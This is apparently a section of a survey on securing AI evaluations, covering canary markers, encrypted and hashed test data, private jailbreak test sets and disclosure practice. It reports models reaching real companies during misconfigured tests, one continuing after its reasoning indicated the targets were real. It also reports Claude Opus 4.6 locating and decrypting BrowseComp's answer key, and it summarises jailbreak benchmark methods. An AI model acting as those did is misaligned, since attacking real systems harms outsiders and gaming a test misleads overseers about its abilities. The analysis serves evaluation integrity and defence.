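In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations this way. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that runs such tests, attributed breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the same issue. Irregular told the developers in late July, and they disclosed the breaches separately. According to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained access to three outside organisations. The models had been told in their instructions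 that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected. In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model continued even though its written reasoning indicated that the systems were real. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* distinguishes these misconfigured tests from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which models broke out of an isolated internal test.

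The network has to enforce the isolation, regardless of the model's instructions. One security specialist quoted by SC Media recommends blocking every outgoing connection by default and logging each attempt. Specialists interviewed in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* add that the model should have no more access than the task requires and that testers need a way to shut it down immediately. They also say that none of these controls should depend on what the model believes about its surroundings.

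Testers should also check that a fictional target's name and web address don't belong to anyone, and try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each series of runs. Irregular has since described work on rechecking its environments and improving its setup documents. The commentary in SC Media also recommends recording the configuration behind every run. If someone finds a fault months later, the testing company can use that record to tell each customer which results it affected.

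## Canary markers, encryption and hashed answers

Test files have to reach the people who run the test, but anything posted on the public web can end up in a model's training data. Some files also contain answers that their owner doesn't want to make public. A canary marker lets developers recognise a test file and leave it out of training. Encryption keeps automated programs from reading the file, and hashing lets people check an answer without being given the correct one.

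Of the three methods, only hashing was meant to prevent misuse. Canary markers and encryption protect the test's validity, and they rely on everyone involved wanting an honest result.

### How a marker works

The practice spread from BIG-bench ("Beyond the Imitation Game"), a large 2022 collection of language tasks. Its creators put the same unique string in each task, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes. They also wanted people who discussed the benchmark online to include it.

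A developer who respects the marker searches the training data for it and deletes every document that contains it. Searching for one exact string takes little computation even in a very large collection, and the developer doesn't need a copy of the test. The search also finds marked pages on which someone has translated or reworded the questions, which a comparison with the original text could miss.

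*BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, recommends putting a marker in the main public code and in every public file of prompts or data, or encrypting the test files. A marker helps developers filter these files out of training data. It can also help a benchmark's creators find out who trained on their data, because a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on text containing it.

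Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own markers, according to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. A developer who filters only on the original string therefore also removes the newer benchmarks' files, even without knowing about them. However, a model that recites the original string could have learned it from any of these benchmarks.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that filtering on markers is voluntary, so it doesn't stop a developer who wants to inflate its scores. Filtering also fails if someone copies the questions without the string. In an early case, OpenAI found BIG-bench too compromised to use, according to *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023).

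A marker could also help people who want to misuse an attack corpus, because they can search for it to find public copies of the file. Marking also weakens one argument for publishing attack prompts, which is that developers can train models to refuse them. Developers can't do this if they delete every marked file. An owner who wants some prompts used for training and others kept for testing could mark only the test prompts.

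### The dispute over filtering

A model shouldn't know the BIG-bench string if its developer deleted every document containing it from the training data. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output the string, and concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Its follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, reports the same of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and lists GPT-4 and two older Claude models as earlier cases.

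According to the follow-up, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter on markers and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. The post describes those methods as weaker because they will miss benchmarks Google didn't think of, blog posts that show a model working through test problems, and conversations such as ornithologists discussing the answer to a question about hummingbirds.

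A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees in a reply under the post. They say Google's filter searches for the benchmark questions themselves, so it should catch the blog posts and what the ornithologists wrote, with or without the string. The commenter thinks this is stronger than filtering on markers, though not perfect, and would do both.

The two methods should fail on different documents.

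| Document in the training data | Search for the marker | Search for the test's text |
|---|---|---|
| Test file with its marker | Removed | Removed |
| Copy of the questions without the marker | Missed | Removed |
| Reworded questions with the marker | Removed | May be missed |
| Marked file from a benchmark the developer doesn't know | Removed | Missed |
| Article that quotes the marker but no questions | Removed | Kept |

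The hummingbird example is a poor argument for markers, because ornithologists chatting about a bird are unlikely to add one. The unknown benchmark is a better argument, because nobody can search for text they don't have. Using both methods removes more test material than either does alone, but it also removes some harmless writing about benchmarks. Which method is better by itself depends on how much benchmark text each one misses, and the exchange contains no measurements of that.

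Anthropic's methods are better documented. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report that accompanies the model, Anthropic says that it used three filters:

- It removed documents with five or more exact matches to question-and-answer pairs from the tests it reports.
- It removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test, in order to catch inexact copies of longer material.
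- It removed documents, and sometimes whole groups of related documents, that contained the BIG-bench marker or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center.

Some test material still got into the training data. Anthropic found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one transcript, Claude had to reduce a probability to lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator. It mistakenly arrived at 27,903/32,768 and added the two numbers to get 60,671. It then gave the correct answer, 237, which doesn't follow from its working. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorisation.

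Anthropic attributes such leaks to differences in formatting, which let documents get past the filters. This might also explain how Opus 4.5 learned the BIG-bench string, if some pages split or slightly altered it, but this is a guess. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* calls the case mysterious and doesn't try to explain it.

After finding the leaks, Anthropic still asked benchmark creators to put markers in their tests, and asked people who publish a model's answers to include them too. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, refers readers to the same description of the filters and warns that contamination may have inflated the model's AIME score of 99.79%. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial to address contamination by keeping outsiders' test questions in a cryptographic "box".

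### What a recited marker proves

The BIG-bench string is too long to guess. If a model recites it with web search switched off, its training data almost certainly contained the string, but not necessarily in a test file. The source could have been a news article, a programmer's list of strings to filter out or, as the review *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes, another blog post. Google's approach would leave such pages in the training data, so Gemini would probably be able to recite the string even if the filter had caught every test question.

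If the test files get into the training data, a model may memorise the marker but not the questions, because the marker is the same in every file. If a benchmark has 200 files, each with the marker and one question, and all of them get in, the training data contains the marker 200 times and each question once.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained small models from scratch on data in which they had planted benchmark questions and their correct answers. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, planting questions four times inflated accuracy by about one percentage point, while planting them 144 times inflated it by 19 points. Much of the effect of the lighter contamination had faded by the end of training.

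Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted different kinds of strings. Those made of rare tokens left the strongest trace, and those made of random tokens left the weakest. Showing a rare-token string 16 times instead of once doubled the measured risk of a leak. The exact figures won't apply to Gemini or Claude, because the largest model they tested had 2.7 billion parameters and larger models tend to memorise more.

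The number of repetitions alone doesn't settle what a model will recall. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and gave some of the emails a secret four-digit code. The team, which works at OpenAI, then had the trained model rank all 10,000 possible codes by likelihood and calculated a quantity called exposure:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

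A code ranked first has the maximum exposure, about 13.3, while one ranked 5,000th, as could happen by pure chance, has an exposure of 1.

In one run with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, different codes appeared between 2 and 64 times. Codes that appeared only twice had clearly raised exposure, and the model could write out many of those that appeared four times. The team then repeated the training with every code appearing exactly twice, and exposure fell to the level expected without memorisation. The codes that appeared twice in the first run were repeated just as often in the second, but the other codes around them, and how often those appeared, had changed.

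A few appearances very late in training could also lead to stronger memorisation than many more appearances earlier. Context mattered most. If the email in the prompt already contained the code, the model learned to copy it and couldn't recall it once the team removed it from the prompt, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable when the prompt hid the code and the model had to learn it from the rest of the email.

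These experiments cover fine-tuning, whereas web pages mostly enter a model's data during pretraining, which is earlier and much longer. They are still a reason to interpret either result of a marker test with caution. A model may recite the marker because it appeared late in training or in a helpful context, yet have learned little else from the same pages. Another model may fail to recite it even after training on every question, particularly if its developer deleted the marked files but not the unmarked copies.

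The AIME transcript is better evidence of training on test items because it concerns the answer to a particular question. A marker can't provide such evidence, but outsiders can use it to decide where to start looking.

### Encrypting the file and publishing the key

Jacovi and colleagues propose a protection that doesn't depend on developers' filters. The benchmark's creator encrypts the test file and posts the key beside it. A zip archive with a password is enough. (They call this a "public key", but mean only that everyone can see it, not the public-key cryptography that secures websites.)

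The key can be public because the encryption is meant to stop crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training data. An ordinary crawler doesn't look for passwords, while a researcher can open the file in seconds. The archive needs a password because some crawlers automatically unpack ordinary compressed files. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest keeping test items out of the previews on dataset websites and adding a licence that forbids people to distribute altered versions, so that nobody posts the decrypted text.

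Encryption doesn't help if the questions and answers were already on the web, as they often are when a benchmark's creator assembles it from existing pages. It also doesn't help once a tester decrypts a question and sends it to a company's model, because the company may keep the input and train on it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore advised researchers not to test such models until the companies offered a way to exclude test data from training. OpenAI had given such a guarantee for some uses since March 2023.

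They also say that they assume sincere actors, and they leave protection against deliberate cheating to other researchers. In 2023 they had no reason to worry about a crawler that could look up the key by itself.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp tests whether an AI agent can find obscure facts on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes its 1,266 human-written questions, whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. The creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't answer them. The answers were available online in encrypted form, and the key was in the benchmark's public source code.

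The encryption used XOR, which compares the text with the key bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the text is 1010 and the key is 0110, the result is 1100, and applying the key again gives back 1010. Anyone who has the key can therefore recover the text with a very short program.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp in early 2026, one setup used several copies of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a coordinating copy had no tools of its own and could only pass work to helpers, which could search the web, open pages and run code.

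In two of the 1,266 problems, the model found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model first searched for the answer in the ordinary way, in one case processing about 30 million tokens across dozens of websites and 12 languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it wrote in its reasoning that such an oddly specific question might have come from a benchmark.

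The model then worked through a list of known benchmarks, ruling out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. Eventually it sent helpers to look for BrowseComp and its decryption method. They found the method and the key in the public code, and the model wrote its own program to apply them. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file's format, so it found another copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. In one case it checked the decrypted answer with a web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

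The model tried the same thing on 16 other problems and failed, for example because the file wasn't in text form or the website required a login. In four cases the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply.

Anthropic corrected its scores on 6 March 2026, after an improved check for cheating flagged more problems.

| Setup | Problems flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
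|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran them; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Single agent | 3 | Counted them as wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |

Each correction removed three correct answers, or 0.24 percentage points. The Decoder says the model used this strategy at rates of 0.87% and 0.24% in the two setups, but those percentages correspond to the 11 and 3 flagged problems. They can't be decryption rates, because decryption succeeded only twice. The other flagged answers presumably came from pages where someone had posted them in plain text. BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out, and encrypting the original file doesn't hide those copies.

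The effect on the score was small. More importantly, the model arrived at the same plan in 18 separate runs, although nobody had suggested it. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a safety failure, because it hadn't restricted how the model could search. But it urges researchers to treat test integrity as a continuing contest rather than something to settle once, when they design the benchmark.

### Consequences for attack corpora

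BrowseComp is a search benchmark, so the model was asked to find hidden information and had the tools to do it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do during a jailbreak test. It does undermine the assumption that automatic readers won't look for a published key.

Someone who wants an attack corpus can download the archive and type in the password printed next to it, without needing a capable model. Encrypting a corpus with a public password is worth doing to keep the prompts out of training data, but for the purpose of assessing misuse risk, the corpus counts as published.

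A jailbreak test usually has no answer key, but an agent with web access might still find the corpus, recognise the request and refuse because it is being tested. The measured attack success rate would then be lower than in real use. Testers can cut off web access or block the sites that host the corpus, much as Anthropic blocked the leaked answers. If they block sites, they have to update the blocklist as people make new copies.

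Login requirements seem to have stopped some attempts on BrowseComp that encryption with a published key would have allowed. An owner can get a similar effect by giving the key only to approved people. The file is then effectively no longer public, and its safety depends on whom the owner approves and what they do with it.

### Checking answers without publishing them

Another compromise is to publish the questions openly but hash the answers so that nobody can read them. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed this for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as questions about biological or cyber weapons. An ordinary benchmark on such a subject would publish each question with its correct answer, which attackers could use as a reference work.

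A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, even a small change to the text gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the hash. To check passwords, websites store the hash of each user's password and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types when logging in.

A hashmark treats each correct answer like a password. Creating one takes several experts and an auditor, who never sees the answers.

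1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer those they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards every question that too few experts answered, and every question on which their hashes disagree.
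4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashes of their answers.

Suppose three experts on metals take part, and the auditor requires at least two answers to each question. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which metal has the highest melting point? | 9f3a | 9f3a | 9f3a | Keep |
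| Which metal is liquid at 20 °C? | 27c0 | 27c0 | 8be1 | Discard |
| Which metal did chemists name after Stockholm? | blank | 5d12 | blank | Discard |

Expert C knew the answer to the second question but wrote "quicksilver" where the others wrote "mercury". The auditor sees only that the hashes differ, so he or she can't tell whether Expert C used a synonym or made a mistake.

Anyone can now test a model with the published question. A tester asks which metal has the highest melting point, hashes the model's answer, "tungsten", and gets 9f3a, the published hash, so the answer is correct. A capital letter or a full stop at the end would change the hash, and the answer would be marked wrong. Agreed rules on spelling and format would prevent these errors, but they can't cover every correct way to phrase an answer.

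The auditor publishes a question q and the value h = H(a, q), where a is the correct answer and H is the hash function. A model's answer a′ is correct if H(a′, q) = h. Including the question in the hash is called salting. It forces an attacker to hash a list of likely answers separately for each question, instead of hashing the list once and checking every published hashmark against it.

### Guessing attacks and slow hashing

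Salting doesn't stop an attacker who works on one question at a time. The attacker can't reverse the hash function, but can hash guesses until one matches. A yes-or-no question needs at most two guesses, and the four-option questions in WMDP would need at most four. The question about melting points needs only 118 at most, one for each chemical element.

Bricman's remedy is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests for one such function, argon2id, a single hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary 2023 processor, so an attacker trying every candidate on such processors would need about one core-minute for each. Each hash also uses 100 mebibytes of memory, which makes it harder to speed up the attack with specialised chips.

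| Possible answers | Time on one core | Time on 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 118 (chemical elements) | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| 10,000 (a list of common chemicals, say) | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 17 hours |

Slow hashing therefore protects an answer only if the attacker can't draw up a short list of candidates. Against someone who can rent a thousand cores for a day, even a million candidates are too few to protect the answer. Bricman accepts this and aims to make the attack expensive enough that other ways of getting the information look more attractive. He also advises experts to choose questions with obscure answers.

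The delay also affects honest testers. Checking one answer to each of 1,000 questions takes almost 17 hours on one core, and checking ten answers per question takes a week unless the tester uses more computers. A more sensitive subject requires a slower hash, which increases the time or computing power everyone needs to run the test.

Language models make guessing easier. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still produce the right answer in its first hundred attempts, and hashing all of them would take less than two hours on one core. The attacker can then use the hashmark to find out which of the hundred is correct. This helps non-experts, who often can't pick out the true answer among plausible ones. Bricman replies that the model must already have contained some of the knowledge, but he concedes that the confirmation has value to an attacker. The problem has probably grown since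 2023, because better models need fewer guesses.

One option is to reveal only the total score and hide which answers are correct. An attacker could still work out which are correct by changing one answer at a time. If the total falls from 40 to 39, the answer just replaced was correct. Bricman found no simple way to prevent this.

### Readable questions and exact answers

The questions in a hashmark stay readable, and a list of what experts consider dangerous may help attackers decide what to look into. Hiding the answers may also encourage people to work them out. Bricman suggests adding many less sensitive questions as decoys, but these make the score harder to interpret. If only 10 of 100 questions concern dangerous knowledge, a model could score 90% without knowing any of it, or 10% while knowing all of it. He considers both cases very unlikely. He also describes a hashmark in stages,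 in which the correct answers to one batch of questions serve as the key to the next, which would hide the most sensitive questions from people who couldn't answer the earlier ones.

Hashing doesn't make anyone report results honestly either. A developer can claim any score, and a model that deliberately answers wrongly will look ignorant. (Publishing a hash of an entire test set in advance is a separate technique, for proving later that nobody has changed the set.) *Hashmarks* is a proposal and reports no trial with real experts or models.

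Hashing answers is unsuitable for most jailbreak tests because they have no single correct answer. A model that complies with a request for a phishing email could write it in countless ways, each with its own hash, and none would match a hash prepared beforehand. A nearly correct set of instructions would also score the same as a refusal. Someone has to read the response, or have a judge read it, to decide whether the defence failed. Hashing also doesn't hide the wording of the attack, because the tester must send the model a readable request.

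A hashmark could still help measure the jailbreak tax, the share of accuracy lost under attack, on sensitive subjects. A tester could question a jailbroken model and count the correct answers without holding the answer key, if each answer is exact, such as a name or a number. The tester would have to count refusals separately, because a refusal and a wrong answer both fail to match. The tester would also learn the correct answer whenever the model gave it, so the test's records would need the same protection as any other harmful output.

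## Private test sets and institutions' rules on access

Encrypting an attack corpus with a public password doesn't keep it from people who would misuse it, and hashing hides only the answers to questions. An owner who wants to test with real attacks without giving them to everyone has to decide who may see them and on what terms.

The owner of a private test set may restrict access to keep working attacks away from people who would misuse them, to stop developers from training on the test, or both. The purpose matters when judging an access rule. Hiding a list of well-known attacks, for example, does little to prevent misuse but can still keep developers from preparing for the test.

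### Why some testers keep the attacks real

Many safeguards react only to particular harms. When Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it published a detailed list of the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Such a classifier is not designed to react to the word "purple" or to a mathematics question. To test whether it catches the harms it is meant to prevent, a tester has to send it requests it should block. In Kim and colleagues' terms, a banned word tests only enforcement, so it cannot show whether the classifier's definition of harm is wrong.

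Tests with real requests have also found large differences between products. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that researches AI security, describes tests of four leading models with harmful requests in these fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cybersecurity. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

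| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI calls this a minimum standard, so the two zeros don't mean that the models are secure. The difference is probably due to safeguards that two of the developers had built for these fields. Only a harmless test on the same four models could show whether a substitute would have missed this difference.

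The same result also supports restricting the material. The individual techniques were already public, but a list of the combinations that worked would give people with harmful aims hundreds of reusable ways to get answers about weapons from two widely used models, without having to pay even the $58.

Restricting access to test requests also helps keep a test valid. If the requests are public, developers can train a model until it refuses those requests and little else. The design of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark helps detect such training.

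### Public and hidden prompts in AILuminate

AILuminate measures how chatbots respond to harmful requests with little or no attack wording. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and defamation. Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts to represent two kinds of user, neither of them an expert attacker. One asks for harmful content outright, while the other knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading excuse for the request.

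MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from this pool, each with 1,000 per category. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other for official grades. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test.

| Version | Prompts | Access to the prompts | Judge | Publishable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
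| Demo | 1,200 | Open licence (CC-BY 4.0) | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | Private | Yes |

Anyone can download the demo prompts, but developers have to contact MLCommons for the full practice set. *Technical Users* describes the demo prompts as a sample of the hidden official test, which would mean that a tenth of that test is public. This seems to be a mistake, because Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) say in *AILuminate Security* that the prompts they took from the demo set belong to the practice set.

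The random division solves a problem that affected Young's comparison of public and new prompts, in which the new prompts also differed in style. In AILuminate, the two sets should be equally difficult on average, so a system that does clearly better on the practice set has probably learned some of those prompts. The difference has to exceed what chance would produce. If a system gives unacceptable responses to a share p of the prompts in each set of n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

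√(2p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 5% and n = 12,000, this is about 0.28 percentage points, so a difference above roughly 0.6 points would be suspicious. Within a single category of 1,000 prompts, the threshold is about 2 points. The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because suppliers could write several prompts as variants of one original, and a system is likely to respond to these similarly.

This comparison detects whether a system has memorised prompts, but not whether it has been tuned to the test. Both sets come from the same suppliers and cover the same categories, so training on the practice prompts may also improve a system's score on the official ones without making it safer elsewhere. MLCommons offers the practice tests to help developers align their systems to the benchmark.

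The official prompts also can't stay completely hidden, because MLCommons has to send them to the system under test. If the system runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives all 12,000 prompts. The reserve prompts partly address this problem, as does running the test on an independently hosted copy of the model, which Andriushchenko and colleagues do with AgentHarm's private tasks.

MLCommons also keeps its judge secret. The judge combines the verdicts of several models, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which models, what data it trained them on or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had the judge could use it to filter a system's output and get a perfect score, as Kim and colleagues did with a toxicity benchmark. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the developers of the first systems tested didn't know the prompts in advance or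 have access to the judge.

### The jailbreak benchmark's paired runs

In October 2025, MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, a draft meant to test the method. Goel and colleagues first sent each of the 1,200 demo prompts, unchanged, to a system and had a judge label the response. A program called the attack generator then rewrote every prompt with every attack tactic, and the same judge labelled the new responses. The judge saw the original request each time, which helped it decide whether a response to a disguised request was harmful.

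| | 39 text models | 5 models that also accept images |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable responses, no attack | 79.89% | 83.25% |
| Acceptable responses under attack | 60.07% | 57.98% |
| Resilience gap | 19.81 points | 25.27 points |
| Systems with a lower grade under attack | 35 | 3 |

The image tests used a separate public set of 400 prompts and only two tactics, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Among the text models, the gap was 15 to 26 points in 11 of the 12 hazard categories. Sexual content had a gap of only 6.4 points, but its score without an attack was already the lowest, at 59.3%.

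Every grade except Excellent depends on S\* = S / S_ref, where S is the system's percentage of unacceptable responses and S_ref is a reference system's. A system is Excellent if S is at most 0.1%. Otherwise, it is Very Good if S\* is at most 0.5, Good if S\* is between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair from 1.5 to just under 3, and Poor from 3 upwards. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, puts the boundaries between these four grades at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that S_ref was about 15.4%. A system could therefore be Good even if the judge considered more than a fifth of its responses unacceptable.

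The judge's errors make the size of the gap uncertain. Goel and colleagues measured its false-safe rate of 17.1% and false-unsafe rate of 29.7% on a set of 921 examples to which they had applied the attack techniques. Suppose these rates also hold for the attack runs on text models, where the judge flagged 39.9% of responses. The true share p of unacceptable responses would then satisfy

0.829p + 0.297(1 − p) = 0.399,

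which gives a p of about 19%. Three in five flagged responses would be false alarms.

The same error rates can't hold for the runs without an attack. The judge flagged only 20.1% of responses in those runs, and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% would have produced more flags even if every response were harmless. Either the 921 examples were unrepresentative, or the judge has a higher false-unsafe rate on responses to attacks. In the second case, using the same judge for both runs doesn't cancel its errors, and they account for part of the 19.81-point gap. The grades have the same weakness, because they compare responses under attack with the reference system's responses to plain requests.

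### What MLCommons disclosed about version 0.5

The requests in version 0.5 are public, but the attacks are secret. This fits the different risks of the two parts, although here the secrecy protects the benchmark more than the public, since the attacks were already widely known and came from published papers. Goel and colleagues won't name the papers because that would let developers prepare for the test.

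Under MLCommons' policy for benchmarks in development, the team tested only open-weight models and didn't name them in the results. The results don't identify the tactics either. The team took candidates from the top 100 open models in a public ranking and skipped any that needed extra engineering to run. The 39 text models are therefore a convenience sample, and the average doesn't directly measure the performance of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

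A company can't use anonymous grades to choose a model. Goel and colleagues themselves argue that developers of secure systems need a benchmark to show their advantage over competitors. A benchmark can do this only if its results name the systems tested.

Hiding the tactics makes the average harder to interpret, because readers can't judge whether the selection resembles what attackers do. A different selection could have produced a quite different average. The two strongest tactics had a large effect, and the weakest had almost none. Because every tactic counts equally, adding weak ones shrinks the average gap without making any system safer. All but one tactic reduced at least one system's score by more than 30 points, and all but one made at least one system respond more acceptably.

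FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is less sensitive to this problem because weak attacks don't add to it, although a poor selection of attacks could still miss a jailbreak. The count also better reflects the attacker's position, since an attacker needs only one success, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that version 0.5 isn't a risk assessment.

A fixed set of attacks doesn't adapt to the model being tested, even if the set is secret. By contrast, PRISM Eval, a company that ran a pilot study for MLCommons, used a program that revised its prompts in response to the target model. In a preliminary analysis, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

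### The February 2026 paper and version 1.0

In a February 2026 paper, Maple and colleagues set a stricter rule for publication. They withhold verbatim templates, along with any settings of prompt-rewriting programs that would materially increase someone's ability to attack. They describe each attack by its mechanism instead and recommend access controls for the benchmark's files. Approved auditors and participants could then repeat a test that the public couldn't. The recommendation doesn't specify who would decide which auditors are qualified.

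The paper sorts attacks by how they manipulate a model and assigns every prompt to exactly one category. Without publishing any prompts, MLCommons could then report, for instance, that a system resists role-play but not encoded text. A developer would learn which weakness to fix but would have to build its own attacks to test the fix. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that such rebuilt attacks are sometimes weaker than the originals.

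The paper contains no benchmark results, and MLCommons stressed when announcing it that it was not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues say they didn't yet know how reliable the judge was on each type of attack. A judge can usually fail on one type without this showing in its overall accuracy, which would make comparisons of systems misleading. The calculation for plain requests in version 0.5 gave a negative result, which supports their caution.

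MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. According to Goel and colleagues, it would use hidden requests as well as hidden attacks and give guidance on which broad families of attack work best. MLCommons also promised a better procedure for disclosing weaknesses and a public leaderboard that names the systems.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives guidance on publication, but in June 2026 the benchmark's page on the MLCommons site listed no version 1.0 release, and MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft. The results page still showed 39 anonymous systems, and the leaderboard that would name systems was still only planned.

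### Gated and partly private datasets

Other owners share real attacks with people who apply for them. One such collection, from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), contains 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreaks in which a person gets past a model's defences over several messages. On 240 requests from HarmBench, the human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks. They also recovered biosecurity knowledge from models whose developers had tried to remove it.

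The collection, MHJ, is on Hugging Face. Researchers have to apply for access and may use it only for non-commercial research. Before releasing it, Li and colleagues removed sensitive items and withheld the full set of model responses. They had lawyers check the rest against US export controls on military goods and on civilian goods with military uses. They obtained explicit permission to attack the commercial models and told the defences' developers about their findings before the release.

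Under these precautions, an approved researcher gets the conversations that led to a harmful answer but not the complete answers. To score a defence, the researcher has to produce new answers and store them safely.

The team justifies the release by arguing that it adds little risk, because many similar hand-written jailbreaks are already in circulation. If so, the application form prevents little misuse. Its main benefits may be that it records who has the file and lets the team refuse some applicants. A drawback of the non-commercial licence is that a company selling jailbreak filters probably couldn't use the prompts to improve its product without separate permission.

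Some owners publish part of a test and keep the rest private. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark of over 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, 500 of which are public. A panel of language models scores responses using criteria specific to each prompt. Scale AI ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce and reports their over-refusal rates beside the risk scores.

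Scale AI says it keeps prompts private to prevent contamination. Keeping them private isn't strong protection against misuse, because the public half already contains expert-written prompts from the same fields. To protect the public, a test's owner would have to withhold the prompts whose content would most help someone cause harm, as Li, Pan and colleagues did when they removed 122 sensitive biology questions from WMDP. But the public and private sets would then differ in content, and that could explain a difference in scores even without contamination. An owner with both aims could first remove the dangerous prompts and then divide the rest at random between the two sets.

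### Reporting and rating new jailbreaks

A tester who finds a new jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. In computer security, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a weakness privately to the product's owner and allow a fixed period, typically 30, 60 or 90 days, for repairs. They may publish when the period ends, even if the owner hasn't responded. The deadline gives the owner a reason to act, and the researchers still get credit.

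Goel and colleagues recommend the same practice for AI. They report that professional organisations in AI research already restrict how authors disclose weaknesses, and that papers which don't comply risk rejection or retraction. They also point to work by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on tiered reporting for biosafety evaluations, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail. They hope to develop or adapt such a system for jailbreaks.

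MLCommons' practice differs from coordinated disclosure in two ways. Goel and colleagues describe the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems but set no date for publishing them. All the tested models are also open-weight, so their owners can repair only the next version. Telling the owners may weaken later tests, because they will have had time to train against the attacks if MLCommons reuses them in version 1.0.

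Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. They propose a reporting system modelled on the one in computer security. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of finding such flaws, but also an interest in better treatment for organisations like his.

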